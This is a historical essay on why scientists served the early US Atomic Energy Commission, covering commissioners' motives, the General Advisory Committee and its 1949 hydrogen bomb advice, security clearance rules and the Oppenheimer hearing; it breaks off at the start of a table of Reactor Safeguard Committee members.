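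The evidence for why later recruits joined is mostly circumstantial. Libby, von Neumann and Seaborg had all advised the Commission part-time before becoming commissioners, so they knew the work and many of the people, and had presumably found the work worth doing. They may have joined out of duty, a taste for influence, or both.

### Whether they came to regulate

Bacher and Smyth could not have joined to license nuclear power plants, because the law that allowed private reactors came only a month before Smyth left. Bacher's accounts of his time on the Commission are about weapons, research funding and new reactors, rather than the safety of the government's own reactors. He proposed a reactor for testing materials, a prototype for powering ships and submarines, and a breeder, which would make more fuel than it used. The Commission did set up Edward Teller's safety panel during his term,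 and he may well have found a bomb emergency more memorable than a safety review. Even so, safety was clearly not his main concern.

Libby is a better test, because he took office just after the new law had given the commissioners final authority over private reactors. Mazuzan and Walker report several of his remarks from the 1955 meetings where the Commission designed its regulatory system. Early that year he warned that "unnecessary regulation" could kill atomic power. He said he had no doubt about the technology itself, and that the question was "whether we can get it there in our lifetime." When the AEC formed its first full-time staff for reactor hazards, he asked whether it could make the change without affecting reactor development. The general manager, Kenneth Nichols, replied that the reactor work might stall without the change.

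Libby then objected to the name of the new licensing office, the Division of Civilian Application, saying that civilian uses of the atom were the business of ten divisions and the Commission itself. He was willing to agree if the new division's function was "to take care of the paper work" and to serve as a point of contact.

He objected only to unnecessary regulation, and he did not stop the AEC from creating either office. Many others in the agency, including non-scientists, shared his fear. But in these exchanges he treated regulation as clerical work or as something that might slow reactor development, never as a reason for being at the AEC.

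## Why leading scientists served part-time on the General Advisory Committee

On October 28, 1946, the day Truman announced the five commissioners, The Harvard Crimson (1946) reported a complaint by William Higinbotham, executive secretary of the Federation of American Scientists, that the president could not find a leading scientist to chair the Commission. By the end of the year, nine prominent scientists and engineers had agreed to advise the Commission part-time as members of the GAC, and no other oversight role at the AEC attracted such eminent people so quickly. They kept their regular jobs, earned very little from the committee and almost never missed a meeting.

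### The nine original members

| Member | Main job in early 1947 | Wartime work | Left the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, chairman | Professor at Caltech, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study | Directed Los Alamos | 1952 |
| James Conant | President of Harvard | Helped direct the bomb project from Washington | 1952 |
| Lee DuBridge | President of Caltech | Directed the radar laboratory at MIT | 1952 |
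| Enrico Fermi | Physicist, University of Chicago | Built the first reactor | 1950 |
| Isidor Rabi | Physicist, Columbia University | Helped lead the MIT radar laboratory | Still serving in late 1954 |
| Hartley Rowe | Vice president, United Fruit Company | Ran a research division under Conant and advised Los Alamos | 1950 |
| Glenn Seaborg | Chemist, University of California | Led the team that discovered plutonium | 1950 |
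| Cyril Smith | Metallurgist, University of Chicago | Worked on making the bomb's metal parts at Los Alamos | Resigned between 1950 and 1952 |
| Hood Worthington | du Pont | Helped build the Hanford plutonium plant | 1948 |

Seven of the committee's nine members worked at universities, two of them as presidents. The Commission suggested names to the U.S. president, and Bacher, who had a large say in the suggestions, chose mostly people he knew. Hewlett and Duncan point out that every member had taken part in the wartime program, unlike most of the commissioners or their staff.

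The committee first met in Washington on Friday, January 3, 1947, where Lilienthal handed out the presidential commissions. A snowstorm had stranded Oppenheimer on his way east, but Conant nominated him as chairman and proposed Rowe as a stand-in. Oppenheimer was already chairman when he arrived on Saturday, and the members re-elected him every January until he left. Bacher testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that Oppenheimer contributed more than anyone else on the committee, according to the edited transcript *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002).

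### Thirty meetings without a staff

The members described their work in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), when three of them were about to complete full six-year terms. They counted 30 scheduled meetings in five and a half years, each lasting two or three days. With rare exceptions, every member attended every one. The surviving minutes support this. The Atomic Energy Commission recorded full attendance at every session of a three-day meeting in March 1951 at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. On the second day the members stopped at 5:05 p.m. and met again at 7:40. But Seaborg was in Europe in October 1949 and missed the committee's most important meeting.

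After each meeting, the committee's chairman sent its findings and advice to the AEC's chairman in a letter, usually highly classified. Members had usually discussed the harder problems with the commissioners first. The committee's members tried to agree on everything and nearly always did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lee DuBridge's Interview*, recorded in 1983, DuBridge said that once the members had reached a decision, Oppenheimer would write a summary or ask someone else to, and the whole group would amend it until everyone was satisfied.

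The committee repeatedly considered hiring a staff but always decided against it, although the military and congressional committees that watched the AEC relied on theirs. Its members thought it inappropriate for part-time scientists to set themselves up as an independent agency. They had only a part-time secretary, first John Manley of Los Alamos and then Richard Dodson of Brookhaven. The minutes also list a Mr. Tomei at every session in March 1951, and Anthony Tomei was the committee's secretary for most of its life. The members depended on the Commission for information and asked it to arrange any meeting they wanted with a contractor or laboratory director.

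In its first year or two the committee often raised questions of its own. Later it increasingly asked the commissioners what decisions they faced and built its agenda around the answers. The habit outlasted Oppenheimer's chairmanship. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) minutes show that in November 1953 the members worked through a series of items from a letter by Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman. Buckley and colleagues admit that this method may have led them to put off some technical problems for too long, and often left them remote from the realities of the decisions they advised on. Two years after a bitter dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the members had reason to stress how modest their role was, but these admissions are more persuasive because they did not help make that case.

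The members knew little about hazards to people. None was competent in biology or medicine, and the Commission set up a separate committee for those fields. The 1952 report lists subjects that were not strictly scientific on which the members had given opinions, including weapons tests, uranium supply, the organization of reactor development and the custody of bombs, but not reactor safety. The committee had heard about hazards by March 1954, when it learned that a bomb test had yielded 14 megatons instead of the expected 2 to 8, and that its fallout raised serious problems (General Advisory Committee, 1954).

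### What membership cost

Thirty meetings of two or three days over five and a half years come to about 11 to 16 days a year. At the statutory rate of $50 a day, a member earned roughly $545 to $820 a year, about what a commissioner made in two or three weeks.

The work was heavier at the start. After eight meetings in 1947, the committee held about five a year.

These figures exclude a lot of work. Subcommittees and panels also met at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and four other places. Members' daily pay presumably covered subcommittee meetings but not reading at home, and there was a lot to read. According to the Atomic Energy Commission minutes, members decided at the March 1951 meeting to spend the whole first day of their next meeting on reading and informal discussion. Seaborg and DuBridge also had to cross the country to reach Washington. As chairman, Oppenheimer had to write the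 letters as well. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he called the committee his "principal preoccupation apart from academic work."

Even if all this doubled the time, an ordinary member gave up about a month a year.

### Why they accepted

Money obviously does not explain this commitment. The other explanations overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from people looking back.

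Curiosity is the motive DuBridge described most directly. He had spent most of the war on radar, and he said that people like him, who knew of the bomb project but had not been at its center, were "quite excited about getting in and finding out more." Los Alamos scientists regularly briefed the committee on their experiments and new ideas, and he remembered the meetings as fascinating. He was speaking 36 years after he joined, but the reason is believable and unheroic. Secrecy strengthened this motive because a physicist who went back to a university in 1946 could not follow the most interesting weapons work from the outside, even if he had helped to start it. Serving on the committee allowed Fermi and Smith to stay informed without returning to Los Alamos.

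Access also brought influence over decisions. On the afternoon of January 4, 1947, Conant and Oppenheimer went straight from the GAC's first meeting to the Pentagon for the first meeting of another committee on atomic energy, which Conant chaired and Oppenheimer belonged to. Several other GAC members sat on overlapping panels, which gave them more influence than any one seat would have.

Friendship and prestige are harder to separate. DuBridge felt "highly honored" to be chosen, especially alongside Seaborg, Fermi, Conant, Rabi and Oppenheimer. Manley told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Oppenheimer had talked him into becoming secretary, and that working with the members was "sort of a thrilling experience." These ties had become strong by 1954, when a hearing ended with Oppenheimer losing his clearance. Of the thirteen people who had served with him on the committee,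 eight testified on his behalf and none appeared for the AEC, according to the witness list in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online index to the hearing. But they had worked together for years by then, so their loyalty may have been a result of serving on the committee and not a reason for joining it.

Some members plausibly felt guilt or duty after Hiroshima, but the evidence is mixed. Oppenheimer said in a lecture in November 1947 that physicists had "known sin." Early in 1946 he had spent two months on a plan for international control of atomic energy, which grew out of ideas he and Rabi had developed. Yet the committee he chaired regularly supported more and better fission bombs, like those dropped on Japan. He might have felt guilty and hoped to steer the program from inside, or he might simply have believed that the country needed the weapons. Duty fits the record more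 easily. Oppenheimer wrote in a 1954 letter that the members had "a duty to respond" to the Commission's questions. But he was defending himself at the time, and he was explaining why they had answered rather than why they had joined.

Several members also had reason to care about money for basic research. DuBridge said part of the AEC's appeal was its plan to support Brookhaven and other research centers. He and Rabi sat on the board of the university group that sponsored Brookhaven, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the AEC's official history. The 1952 report lists two areas that members knew firsthand. One was Los Alamos, and the other was the support of basic physical science and the training of scientists. If they joined to get money for universities, though, the first year must have disappointed them. The AEC's research director had only $10 million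 for fiscal year 1948 and was wary of paying for basic research outside the AEC's own laboratories. An interest in research funding also does not explain why Worthington or Rowe, who worked for a fruit company, joined.

Scientists could act on all of these motives more easily because GAC members kept their university posts. DuBridge had become president of Caltech only on September 1, 1946, according to Caltech's *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)*, and he could hardly have left for Washington four months later. Recruitment for the full-time seats offers strong evidence that this mattered, since by Bacher's account several leaders of wartime research refused in the autumn of 1946 to stay longer in Washington. The two posts differed in other ways too, as GAC members faced no Senate hearings and did not have to answer for the agency's mistakes. But these scientists could have taken other part-time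 posts, so the schedule alone does not explain why they wanted this one. DuBridge, at least, wanted the chance to see inside the program and work with good colleagues.

### Influence in 1947

At the first meeting the members decided they could not be close enough to daily operations to act as technical consultants, so they would advise on major policy. They began that afternoon by suggesting several names to the general manager, Carroll Wilson, who wanted a director of research. Wilson also asked for help with two laboratories he had inherited from the Army's plans, Brookhaven and a General Electric laboratory, for which the Commission had struggled to form a policy. Seaborg proposed that the AEC declassify technical data faster and excuse some laboratory employees from security clearance. Before the weekend was over, Conant suggested three subcommittees, on research, materials and production.

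Hewlett and Duncan expected such a group to have great influence until the commissioners had learned their jobs and Wilson had trained a staff. In a 1947 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission credited the committee's "continuing counsel" with helping its efforts to stimulate research.

It is harder to trace particular decisions to the committee. Around the end of 1947, the Commission suddenly decided to concentrate all its reactor development at Argonne. The committee's members later listed the organization of reactor work among the subjects on which they had advised, so they probably influenced this decision, though they may not have originated it. They also planned to spend part of December 29 and 30, 1947, reviewing Los Alamos's proposals for the next bomb tests. They discussed the hydrogen bomb in 1947 and 1948, and Oppenheimer wrote that they told the Commission how unclear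 the technical problems still were and urged it to encourage Los Alamos's modest research.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of October 1949

The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and its power had no obvious upper limit. The committee's members had not joined to stop it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the leading scientists changed their minds about the weapon, some more than once. Fermi and Oppenheimer supported the idea during the war and opposed it in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer and Conant endorsed the AEC's efforts, with some doubts, until September 1949.

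The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 led the AEC to call a special meeting of the committee for the end of October. The AEC asked whether its existing program was adequate and whether a new one should include a crash program for the Super. The members heard from the diplomat George Kennan, General Omar Bradley and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber, among others, and then talked at length with the commissioners.

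The committee recommended a larger effort in almost every direction, including more uranium and plutonium, more work on battlefield weapons, and research on "boosted" bombs, which use a small fusion reaction to strengthen a fission explosion. But its members unanimously opposed a crash program for the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. They gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests.

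The committee members disagreed about what should follow, so they added two annexes. Conant, DuBridge, Smith, Rowe, Oppenheimer and Oliver Buckley, who had replaced Worthington, signed one. Fermi and Rabi signed the other, which called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." Galison and Bernstein write that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building it even if the Soviet Union did, while Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would then have to build it too.

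DuBridge's own objection was mostly technical. His experience with radar had taught him that a crash program made sense only once scientists understood the theory and could see that only practical problems remained. Each briefing on the Super from Edward Teller, its main advocate, seemed to him to show the design going backward, because it needed more and more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. DuBridge also feared that the program would speed up the arms race, and he wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. He recalled 33 years later that Fermi disliked using the word "moral" about the decision, but this fits poorly with the annex Fermi signed and suggests that DuBridge's memory had drifted.

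Critics later suspected that Oppenheimer had led the other members to oppose the program. DuBridge said Strauss accused Oppenheimer of having "hypnotized" them. In DuBridge's account, Oppenheimer, as chairman, asked each member in turn for an opinion and gave his own only after they had all opposed the program. This is good evidence about the meeting but not about what happened before it. DuBridge's interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, said Conant had already told Oppenheimer that the program would go ahead over his dead body. DuBridge said this did not come up at the meeting.

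Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the United States would try to build the Super. He overruled the committee on the question it cared about most, but not on the rest of its report. The AEC eventually expanded production of bomb material substantially, much as the members had advised.

### Recruitment after the defeat

After the president publicly rejected the committee's main advice, six members left when their terms ended. Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg left in the summer of 1950, and Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left in 1952. The 1946 Act had staggered the first appointments, so that three ended after two years, three after four and three after six. These six departures therefore do not show whether the members wanted to stay or whether the president would have reappointed them. Smith did resign early, but Oppenheimer's letter gives no reason.

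The committee's replacement members were at least close to the standard of the people they replaced. In 1950 it gained Willard Libby, Walter Whitman of MIT and Eger Murphree, the president of Standard Oil's development company. John von Neumann later took Smith's seat. Physics Today's *Miscellany* (1952) announced three more replacements: James Fisk, the AEC's former research director; John Warner, the president of the Carnegie Institute of Technology; and Eugene Wigner, a Princeton physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Attendance also held up, with every member present in November 1953 and March 1954.

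Rabi's return is the best single piece of evidence that scientists thought a seat on the committee worth having. He had signed the harsher of the two annexes and lost the argument. He had also testified in April 1954 for his friend Oppenheimer, who had argued alongside him, and had seen what happened to him. When Rabi's appointment expired that year, he could easily have left, but he accepted another. In November, according to Atomic Energy Commission minutes, the members unanimously kept him as chairman.

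The defeat may have affected which people the government asked, or which of them agreed. Von Neumann had favored the hydrogen bomb, so Truman's decision gave him no reason to stay away. If an opponent of the bomb turned down an informal invitation in 1950, there might be no record of it. The controversy also had consequences outside the committee. Galison and Bernstein note that, by some accounts, Conant lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because of his opposition. DuBridge remembered old friends denouncing him for even thinking of supporting Oppenheimer. His career did not obviously suffer, since he chaired another government science committee from 1952 to 1956 and later advised President Nixon.

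*The nuclear oracles* (1987), Richard Sylves's history of the committee from 1947 to 1977, covers a much longer period. Working mainly from declassified meeting records, Sylves traced members' appointments and careers and the connections between them. The committee continued to attract prominent scientists, including Teller, whose project it had tried to hold back in 1949, and it outlasted the AEC by about two years. Sylves writes less about the politics outside the committee, and Tomei, its long-serving secretary, read every version of the manuscript, so the book is a better guide to who served than to who stayed away.

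## Security clearance and loyalty inquiries as deterrents

Most scientists who worked for or advised the AEC needed a clearance, official permission to see secret nuclear information, which the government gave only after investigating their character, associations and loyalty. Scientists complained about the process throughout the AEC's early years, and some warned that it would keep good people out of public service. There is plenty of evidence that the process caused delay and distress, but much less that scientists turned down particular jobs because of it. The same rules covered the people who built reactors, which limits how much the rules can explain about the appeal of oversight.

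### What a recruit of 1947 went through

The Army had few fixed rules for clearance during the war. *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965) describes how a security officer in each area read the investigators' reports and decided the ordinary cases. Because nuclear talent was scarce, the Army cleared many doubtful people as calculated risks and kept some of them under surveillance. It dismissed or transferred the people it rejected, without publicity or a hearing.

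Under the 1946 Act, the FBI had to report on a person's character, associations and loyalty before the AEC could let them see "Restricted Data", the Act's term for secret nuclear information. The AEC then had to decide that access would not "endanger the common defense and security." The same rules applied to contractors' employees and the AEC's own. People who had worked for the Army's program kept an interim clearance while the FBI investigated them again.

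Under procedures that the general manager issued in February 1947, a recruit first filled in a questionnaire. A field office sent it through Washington to the FBI, and the AEC's security staff read the FBI's report. If the report contained nothing unfavorable, the acting director of security granted the clearance. If it contained "derogatory information", a second reader reviewed it. When that reader thought the information minor, the AEC cleared the recruit but drew the field office's attention to the information. When it looked serious, the staff held the case for more investigation or passed it to the general manager, who could grant the clearance, deny it, drop the application or refer the case to the commissioners. From May 1947 he could also appoint a temporary board to advise him.

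In 1947 the AEC had no precise written standard for what counted as derogatory information. The term "associations" was especially broad, since a person could be denied clearance because of what a friend or relative believed. In 1954 a professor who had testified at a colleague's clearance hearing described denials in which officials had counted against people their past membership in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, or the fact that a brother had learned Russian. The professor did not name the people or the agencies, so these stories are hard to check. A recruit in 1947 had no right to a hearing to answer derogatory information, but the AEC sometimes offered an informal interview if it thought an explanation might settle the matter.

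Nearly all recruits to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) only had to complete a questionnaire and wait for clearance. In June 1947, Lilienthal asked two lawyers, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, to examine the AEC's methods. They expected it to process 74,000 clearances that year, with derogatory information in about 250 cases, or roughly one in 300. They studied 67 such cases and concluded that the AEC had done "substantial justice." In February 1948, the AEC reported that the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full background investigations.

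The few people with difficult cases could wait months for a decision. Hewlett and Duncan describe a Brookhaven employee who had already been suspended for four months by early June 1947. The commissioners did not decide the case until July 29, when they voted four to one to follow an outside panel's recommendation to grant clearance. Over the same week or so, they considered thirteen cases, some of which had been pending since January. They cleared three people, denied clearance to six and put off the other four for further investigation. They also recommended new hearings for three of the six they had refused.

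This refusal rate was high because these were the hardest cases left over from the Army. The commissioners hated the work. Lilienthal thought that refusing a physicist clearance was much like giving him a police record without a trial. He dreaded the days when he had "to play God and decide on ex parte evidence", meaning evidence from one side only.

### Written rules and hearings

Alexander and Finley recommended precise written standards, a way to appeal, and some chance for applicants to explain or contradict what the FBI had reported. They also warned that a right to a hearing might go far beyond normal government practice and could expose the FBI's informants. The GAC had already suggested a review board of distinguished jurists. By the end of 1947 the AEC was setting up a five-member Personnel Security Review Board under Owen Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice. Only one member,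 Karl Compton of MIT, was a scientist. The members resigned in the summer of 1948, and the AEC did not announce a permanent replacement until March 1949.

The AEC made its largest changes on April 15, 1948. It let local managers grant clearances, but only the general manager could deny one. It gave the managers nine interim criteria for judging derogatory information. It also created a hearing procedure. A person whose clearance was in doubt received the reasons in as much detail as security allowed, and could appear before a local board with a lawyer and witnesses. Anyone who faced an adverse recommendation could appeal to the review board in Washington. The AEC published fuller criteria in January 1949.

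At first, however, only people already in the program could ask for a hearing. Young notes that the AEC did not extend this right to applicants until September 19, 1950. For more than three and a half years, an investigator's report could lead the AEC to reject a scientist it had wanted to hire, and the scientist could not appeal. This was the rule most likely to discourage newcomers, since the 1948 reforms protected only those who had already joined.

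Other federal employees went through a separate loyalty program, which President Truman created in March 1947 by Executive Order 9835. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) describes its terms.

| | AEC clearance | General loyalty program, 1947 to 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | AEC employees, and contractors' employees who needed secret data | Employees of federal departments and agencies, and applicants |
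| Usual investigation | Full FBI background investigation (a check of FBI files for many construction workers) | Check of government files, with inquiries to schools, employers and references |
| Test | Whether access would endanger the common defense and security | Whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal; from April 1951, whether there was reasonable doubt of loyalty |
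| Subject of inquiry | Character, associations and loyalty | Loyalty, including membership of suspect organizations |

The AEC's test was broader than the one for ordinary civil servants, so a recruit had to satisfy investigators about more of his life. As Wulf explains, a loyal person could be a security risk because of heavy drinking or loose talk. Losing an AEC clearance therefore did not in principle mean that the government thought someone disloyal, though few newspaper readers would have noticed the difference.

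In 1952 Congress allowed the Civil Service Commission to carry out some of the AEC's security investigations, because the AEC had gradually found that sending all of them to the FBI was, in Young's words, "both time consuming and unnecessary."

### Accusations at Oak Ridge and against Edward Condon

Clearance was supposed to be confidential between a scientist and the AEC, but members of Congress could make a case public. In June 1947 Representative J. Parnell Thomas, who chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee, wrote in *Liberty* magazine that the production plants, and especially the laboratory at Oak Ridge, were "heavily infested" with "Communist suspects." He wanted to give the program back to the Army. Lilienthal asked his staff to find out how Thomas had gained access to the files of employees whom the AEC was having trouble clearing.

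The Joint Committee sent two investigators of its own. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the investigators found poor fences, too few guards and low morale at the laboratory, but not the glaring failures that Thomas had described. They also concluded that about fifteen laboratory employees should lose their jobs on security grounds. In July the *New York Sun* reported a theft of atomic secrets from Oak Ridge, but the AEC had no evidence of one. The real theft had taken place at Los Alamos in March 1946, before the AEC existed, when two Army sergeants took secret papers as souvenirs.

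Thomas's committee also pursued Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Newspapers had attacked him by July 1947, and in 1948 the committee publicly called him a weak link in atomic security. His work gave him access to nuclear secrets, so the AEC had to reinvestigate him under the 1946 Act. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda* (1948) for the week of July 6 shows that the commissioners took up his clearance themselves in a closed session. They announced a week later that they had cleared him. Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reports that all five had read the results of two FBI investigations and had "no question whatever" about his loyalty.

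Condon kept his clearance under the AEC's procedure, but the procedure could not prevent months of public accusation against him. Another scientist might reasonably have decided that a prominent government post was not worth the risk.

Congress had better reasons for concern than Thomas's article suggests. The AEC had inherited millions of documents without a complete inventory, and a Soviet spy ring had been exposed in Canada in 1946. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Some senators also thought that public confidence mattered in its own right. In January 1949 a radio commentator attacked the AEC for clearing Frank Graham, a university president who headed an educational institute at Oak Ridge and had joined several groups with alleged Communist influence. Senator Eugene Millikin told Lilienthal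 that he had no doubt of Graham's integrity, but he still thought it wiser to refuse such a person than to undermine trust in the AEC. His position was coherent, but it meant that a loyal scientist would have to accept a damaging refusal for the sake of the agency's reputation.

### The fellowship dispute of 1948 and 1949

The AEC paid for fellowships in the biomedical and physical sciences, and was beginning to use others to train radiation safety specialists. The National Research Council, a private scientific body, chose the biomedical and physical science fellows. These fellows did not work for the AEC and their research was unclassified, so the law did not require the FBI to investigate them.

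In June 1948 the commissioners learned that a fellowship applicant had belonged to the Communist Party. Lilienthal saw a chance to defend a principle, and Bacher and two other commissioners agreed with him that the AEC should grant the fellowship. Commissioner Lewis Strauss, who had missed the meeting, objected, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's official history chapter on the AEC's administration. The AEC had a limited number of places and hoped that some fellows would later join its program, so Strauss asked why it should train someone it could not clear instead of someone it could.

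Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked for an explanation on July 30 and waited 73 days for an answer. Meanwhile, the AEC's lawyers had concluded that the law did not require clearance for fellows who saw no secret information. Detlev Bronk, the chairman of the National Research Council, argued that clearance for ordinary academic study could damage the freedom of American education. The AEC told Hickenlooper that it was balancing security and scientific freedom.

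The compromise lasted until the spring of 1949, when Senator Clyde Hoey of North Carolina asked about a professed Communist at his state's university who had won an award. The student testified before the Joint Committee on May 18. By then the *New York Daily News* had reported that uranium was missing from the AEC's Argonne laboratory, which made it much harder for Lilienthal to ask senators to trust his judgment. He told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that loyalty oaths and background investigations threatened academic freedom, and that one Communist student could hardly overturn the government. The subcommittee's members insisted that public money must not educate subversives. Hickenlooper had already said that private foundations could, within reason, educate anyone they liked, but the government could not.

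Because the subcommittee controlled the AEC's funding, it could write its view into law. By 1950, fellows needed a clearance even for unclassified study. The physicist Samuel Allison cited this requirement in a speech to the American Physical Society as an example of how secrecy endangered science.

The dispute mattered for recruitment because it extended investigation to students who might never do secret work. Henry Smyth made this point at his confirmation hearing in May 1949, a week before the appropriations hearing. He told Hickenlooper that he disliked paying to train a Communist, but disliked even more a procedure that might penalize young people with inquiring and still unsophisticated minds. The senators confirmed him to the Commission despite his disagreement with Congress on this subject.

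### Who actually stayed away

Lilienthal made the most direct official claim that security inquiries deterred recruits. In September 1948 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the AEC was finding it increasingly hard to persuade outstanding people to serve, because they were reluctant to expose themselves and their careers to misunderstanding. He was in a good position to know, but he was also campaigning for more liberal security rules, and he did not name anyone who had refused.

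Members of the GAC were equally unhappy. At their June 1948 meeting, Glenn Seaborg complained that security was straining relations between the AEC and scientists. Enrico Fermi called security a ridiculous fetish and suspected that statistics on the people the AEC had dismissed, suspended or refused would show the system was inadequate. Oppenheimer wanted officials with enough courage to take a reasonable risk in favor of an individual. Yet all three served out their terms, so their complaints are evidence that the system irritated scientists who were willing to tolerate it.

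A few reports come closer to showing that the AEC lost scientists' work or advice. During the 1949 hearings on Lilienthal's management, a scientist at Oak Ridge asked to stop working on plutonium recovery. According to the official history, he feared for his reputation more than for his health. The professor who wrote in 1954 knew of "very able scientists" who had refused to advise the AEC. They expected to pass the investigation but thought it absurd in fields such as general genetics, where an adviser had no need to see secrets. The professor also described a friend who won clearance after two years of effort and expense but by then no longer wanted the job. These examples are the most useful because they concern particular decisions, but all except the Oak Ridge case rest on one anonymous account of other people's motives.

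Better figures exist for the general loyalty program, which Wulf reports referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards between 1947 and 1953. The government removed or refused 560 of them on loyalty grounds, while 6,828 withdrew, about twelve for every removal or refusal. Some may have given up in disgust, but others had probably found different work while they waited, or expected to fail. The figures cover the whole government and include only people whose reports had raised a question, but they suggest that a count of formal denials greatly understates how many candidates an agency loses during an investigation.

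Vacancies are harder to use as evidence of deterrence. In mid-1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, could not find a director of security because every qualified candidate had refused. But he was also struggling to find directors of engineering and public information. When he tried to hire field office managers that July, the recorded obstacle was a $14,000 salary ceiling, which he overcame by offering more.

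In an emergency, the 1946 Act let the AEC reduce delay by employing people before the FBI had finished investigating them. Hickenlooper and others on the Joint Committee attacked this practice in 1949, but Young found that the AEC later revoked an extremely small percentage of these clearances. The AEC could probably have hired more people this way at little risk to security if Congress had tolerated occasional mistakes.

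### The burden on overseers and on laboratory staff

Laboratory scientists and overseers went through similar investigations, but the AEC's full-time safety reviewers had more to lose. They were usually AEC employees, who lost their jobs if they were denied clearance. Most laboratory scientists worked for contractors. A contractor's employee who was denied clearance lost only access to secret data, and the contractor could move him to unclassified work if it had any.

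It was also harder to remove classified work from the job of reviewing reactor hazards, because a reviewer had to see the designs of secret reactors. A chemist at a national laboratory might switch to an unclassified problem, and a university physicist could do basic research with AEC money. By 1950 the AEC had more than 125 contracts for basic research at universities and private institutions.

Part-time advisers were safer because they still had a university or company to return to if they lost their clearance, although the publicity could follow them there. They also had less reason to put up with an investigation, since they did not depend on the AEC for a living. This fits the professor's account, in which the people who refused were potential advisers.

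AEC officials who planned new reactors needed the same clearance as those who regulated reactor safety, and they would also have lost their jobs without it. The clearance rules can therefore help explain why a scientist preferred a laboratory or a university to the AEC's own staff, but not why someone who had accepted a government job would choose reactor development over reactor safety.

### The Oppenheimer hearing and later advisers

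By the end of 1953 Oppenheimer had left the GAC but was still a consultant to the AEC. According to *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the agency notified him on December 23 that it had suspended his clearance and gave him a list of allegations. In January he asked for a hearing, and in March, after three extensions, he sent his answer. The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before a board of Gordon Gray, a university president; Thomas Morgan, a businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. Oppenheimer had four lawyers and the right to object to any member of the board. He had far more procedural protection than an applicant in 1947, so the case also shows the limits of the reforms.

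Gray and Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal but voted against restoring his clearance, partly because he lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb program, which he had opposed as an adviser in 1949. Evans dissented. On June 29 the commissioners upheld the denial by four votes to one, but the majority instead cited defects of character and his associations with Communists. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the majority as saying that these associations went "far beyond the tolerable limits of prudence and self-restraint." The AEC had known about most of them for years. Commissioner Thomas Murray also voted against Oppenheimer, but Murray (1954) wrote that the majority had misread the evidence and that the real issue was the meaning of loyalty.

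Smyth (1954) answered in the same *Decision and Opinions* that Oppenheimer was "completely loyal" and not a security risk. He argued that the Commission had to look ahead and ask whether employing Oppenheimer would serve the American people, and he thought it would.

For a future adviser, the disagreement over reasons was almost as worrying as the verdict. A scientist could avoid Communist friends, but could not easily give honest advice and ensure that it never seemed insufficiently enthusiastic. Wulf cites the case as an example of officials using a security proceeding to fight over military policy, "with removal as the price of defeat." The AEC could have avoided the hearing by letting Oppenheimer's appointment as a consultant expire, as it was soon due to do.

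Many scientists were angry. The Federation of American Scientists issued two statements on how to protect present and prospective government employees (Aftergood, 2006, *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*). Scientists had already organized to help one another with security and loyalty cases. Physics Today's *Loyalty and Security* describes a federation committee in New Haven that kept a file of current regulations and gave informal advice to those who asked.

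Nobody seems to have measured how many scientists refused to advise the government because of the hearing. In 1954 the professor expected harm to government laboratories but admitted that its extent would probably never be known. Recruitment continued at the top of the AEC. Rabi stayed on the GAC, and Libby and von Neumann soon joined the Commission. But these men already knew the agency well and had held clearances for years, so their decisions are weak evidence of how a younger scientist considering a first application in 1954 would have reacted.

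James Beckerley's departure is better documented. He was a physicist who had directed classification at the AEC since 1949, helping decide what information should stay secret. He resigned in the spring of 1954, partly because he thought Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, was too strict. In March 1953 Beckerley had said publicly that it was time to stop pretending the Soviet Union lacked the skills and plants to make bomb material. His resignation shows that security policy could drive an experienced official out of the AEC. But he objected to how much the government kept secret, and there is no sign that he minded the investigation of his own past. He did not turn against oversight work either, and later co-edited a standard reference on reactor safety and, in the 1970s, worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

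## The first reactor safety panels, 1947 to 1953

Clearance rules burdened both builders and overseers. The Reactor Safeguard Committee, which the AEC created in June 1947, is a more direct test of whether regulatory work appealed to scientists. The committee had no laboratory to run and no research money to give out, and its members' job was to work out how other people's reactors could go wrong.

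### The members

During the war, reactor designers had taken risks that Hewlett and Duncan consider unacceptable in a technology meant for civilian use. By 1947 the AEC's laboratories and contractors were planning several new types of reactor and wanted to build some near their existing laboratories, which were near cities. The GAC recommended a panel to examine the dangers, covering fields that Oppenheimer described as "general deviltry." The panel sent its recommendations to the AEC's general manager. By February 1948 it had six members.

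| Member | Field | Main job in early 1948 | Still reviewing reactors in 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller, chairman | Physics | Institute for Nuclear Studies, Chicago | Yes |
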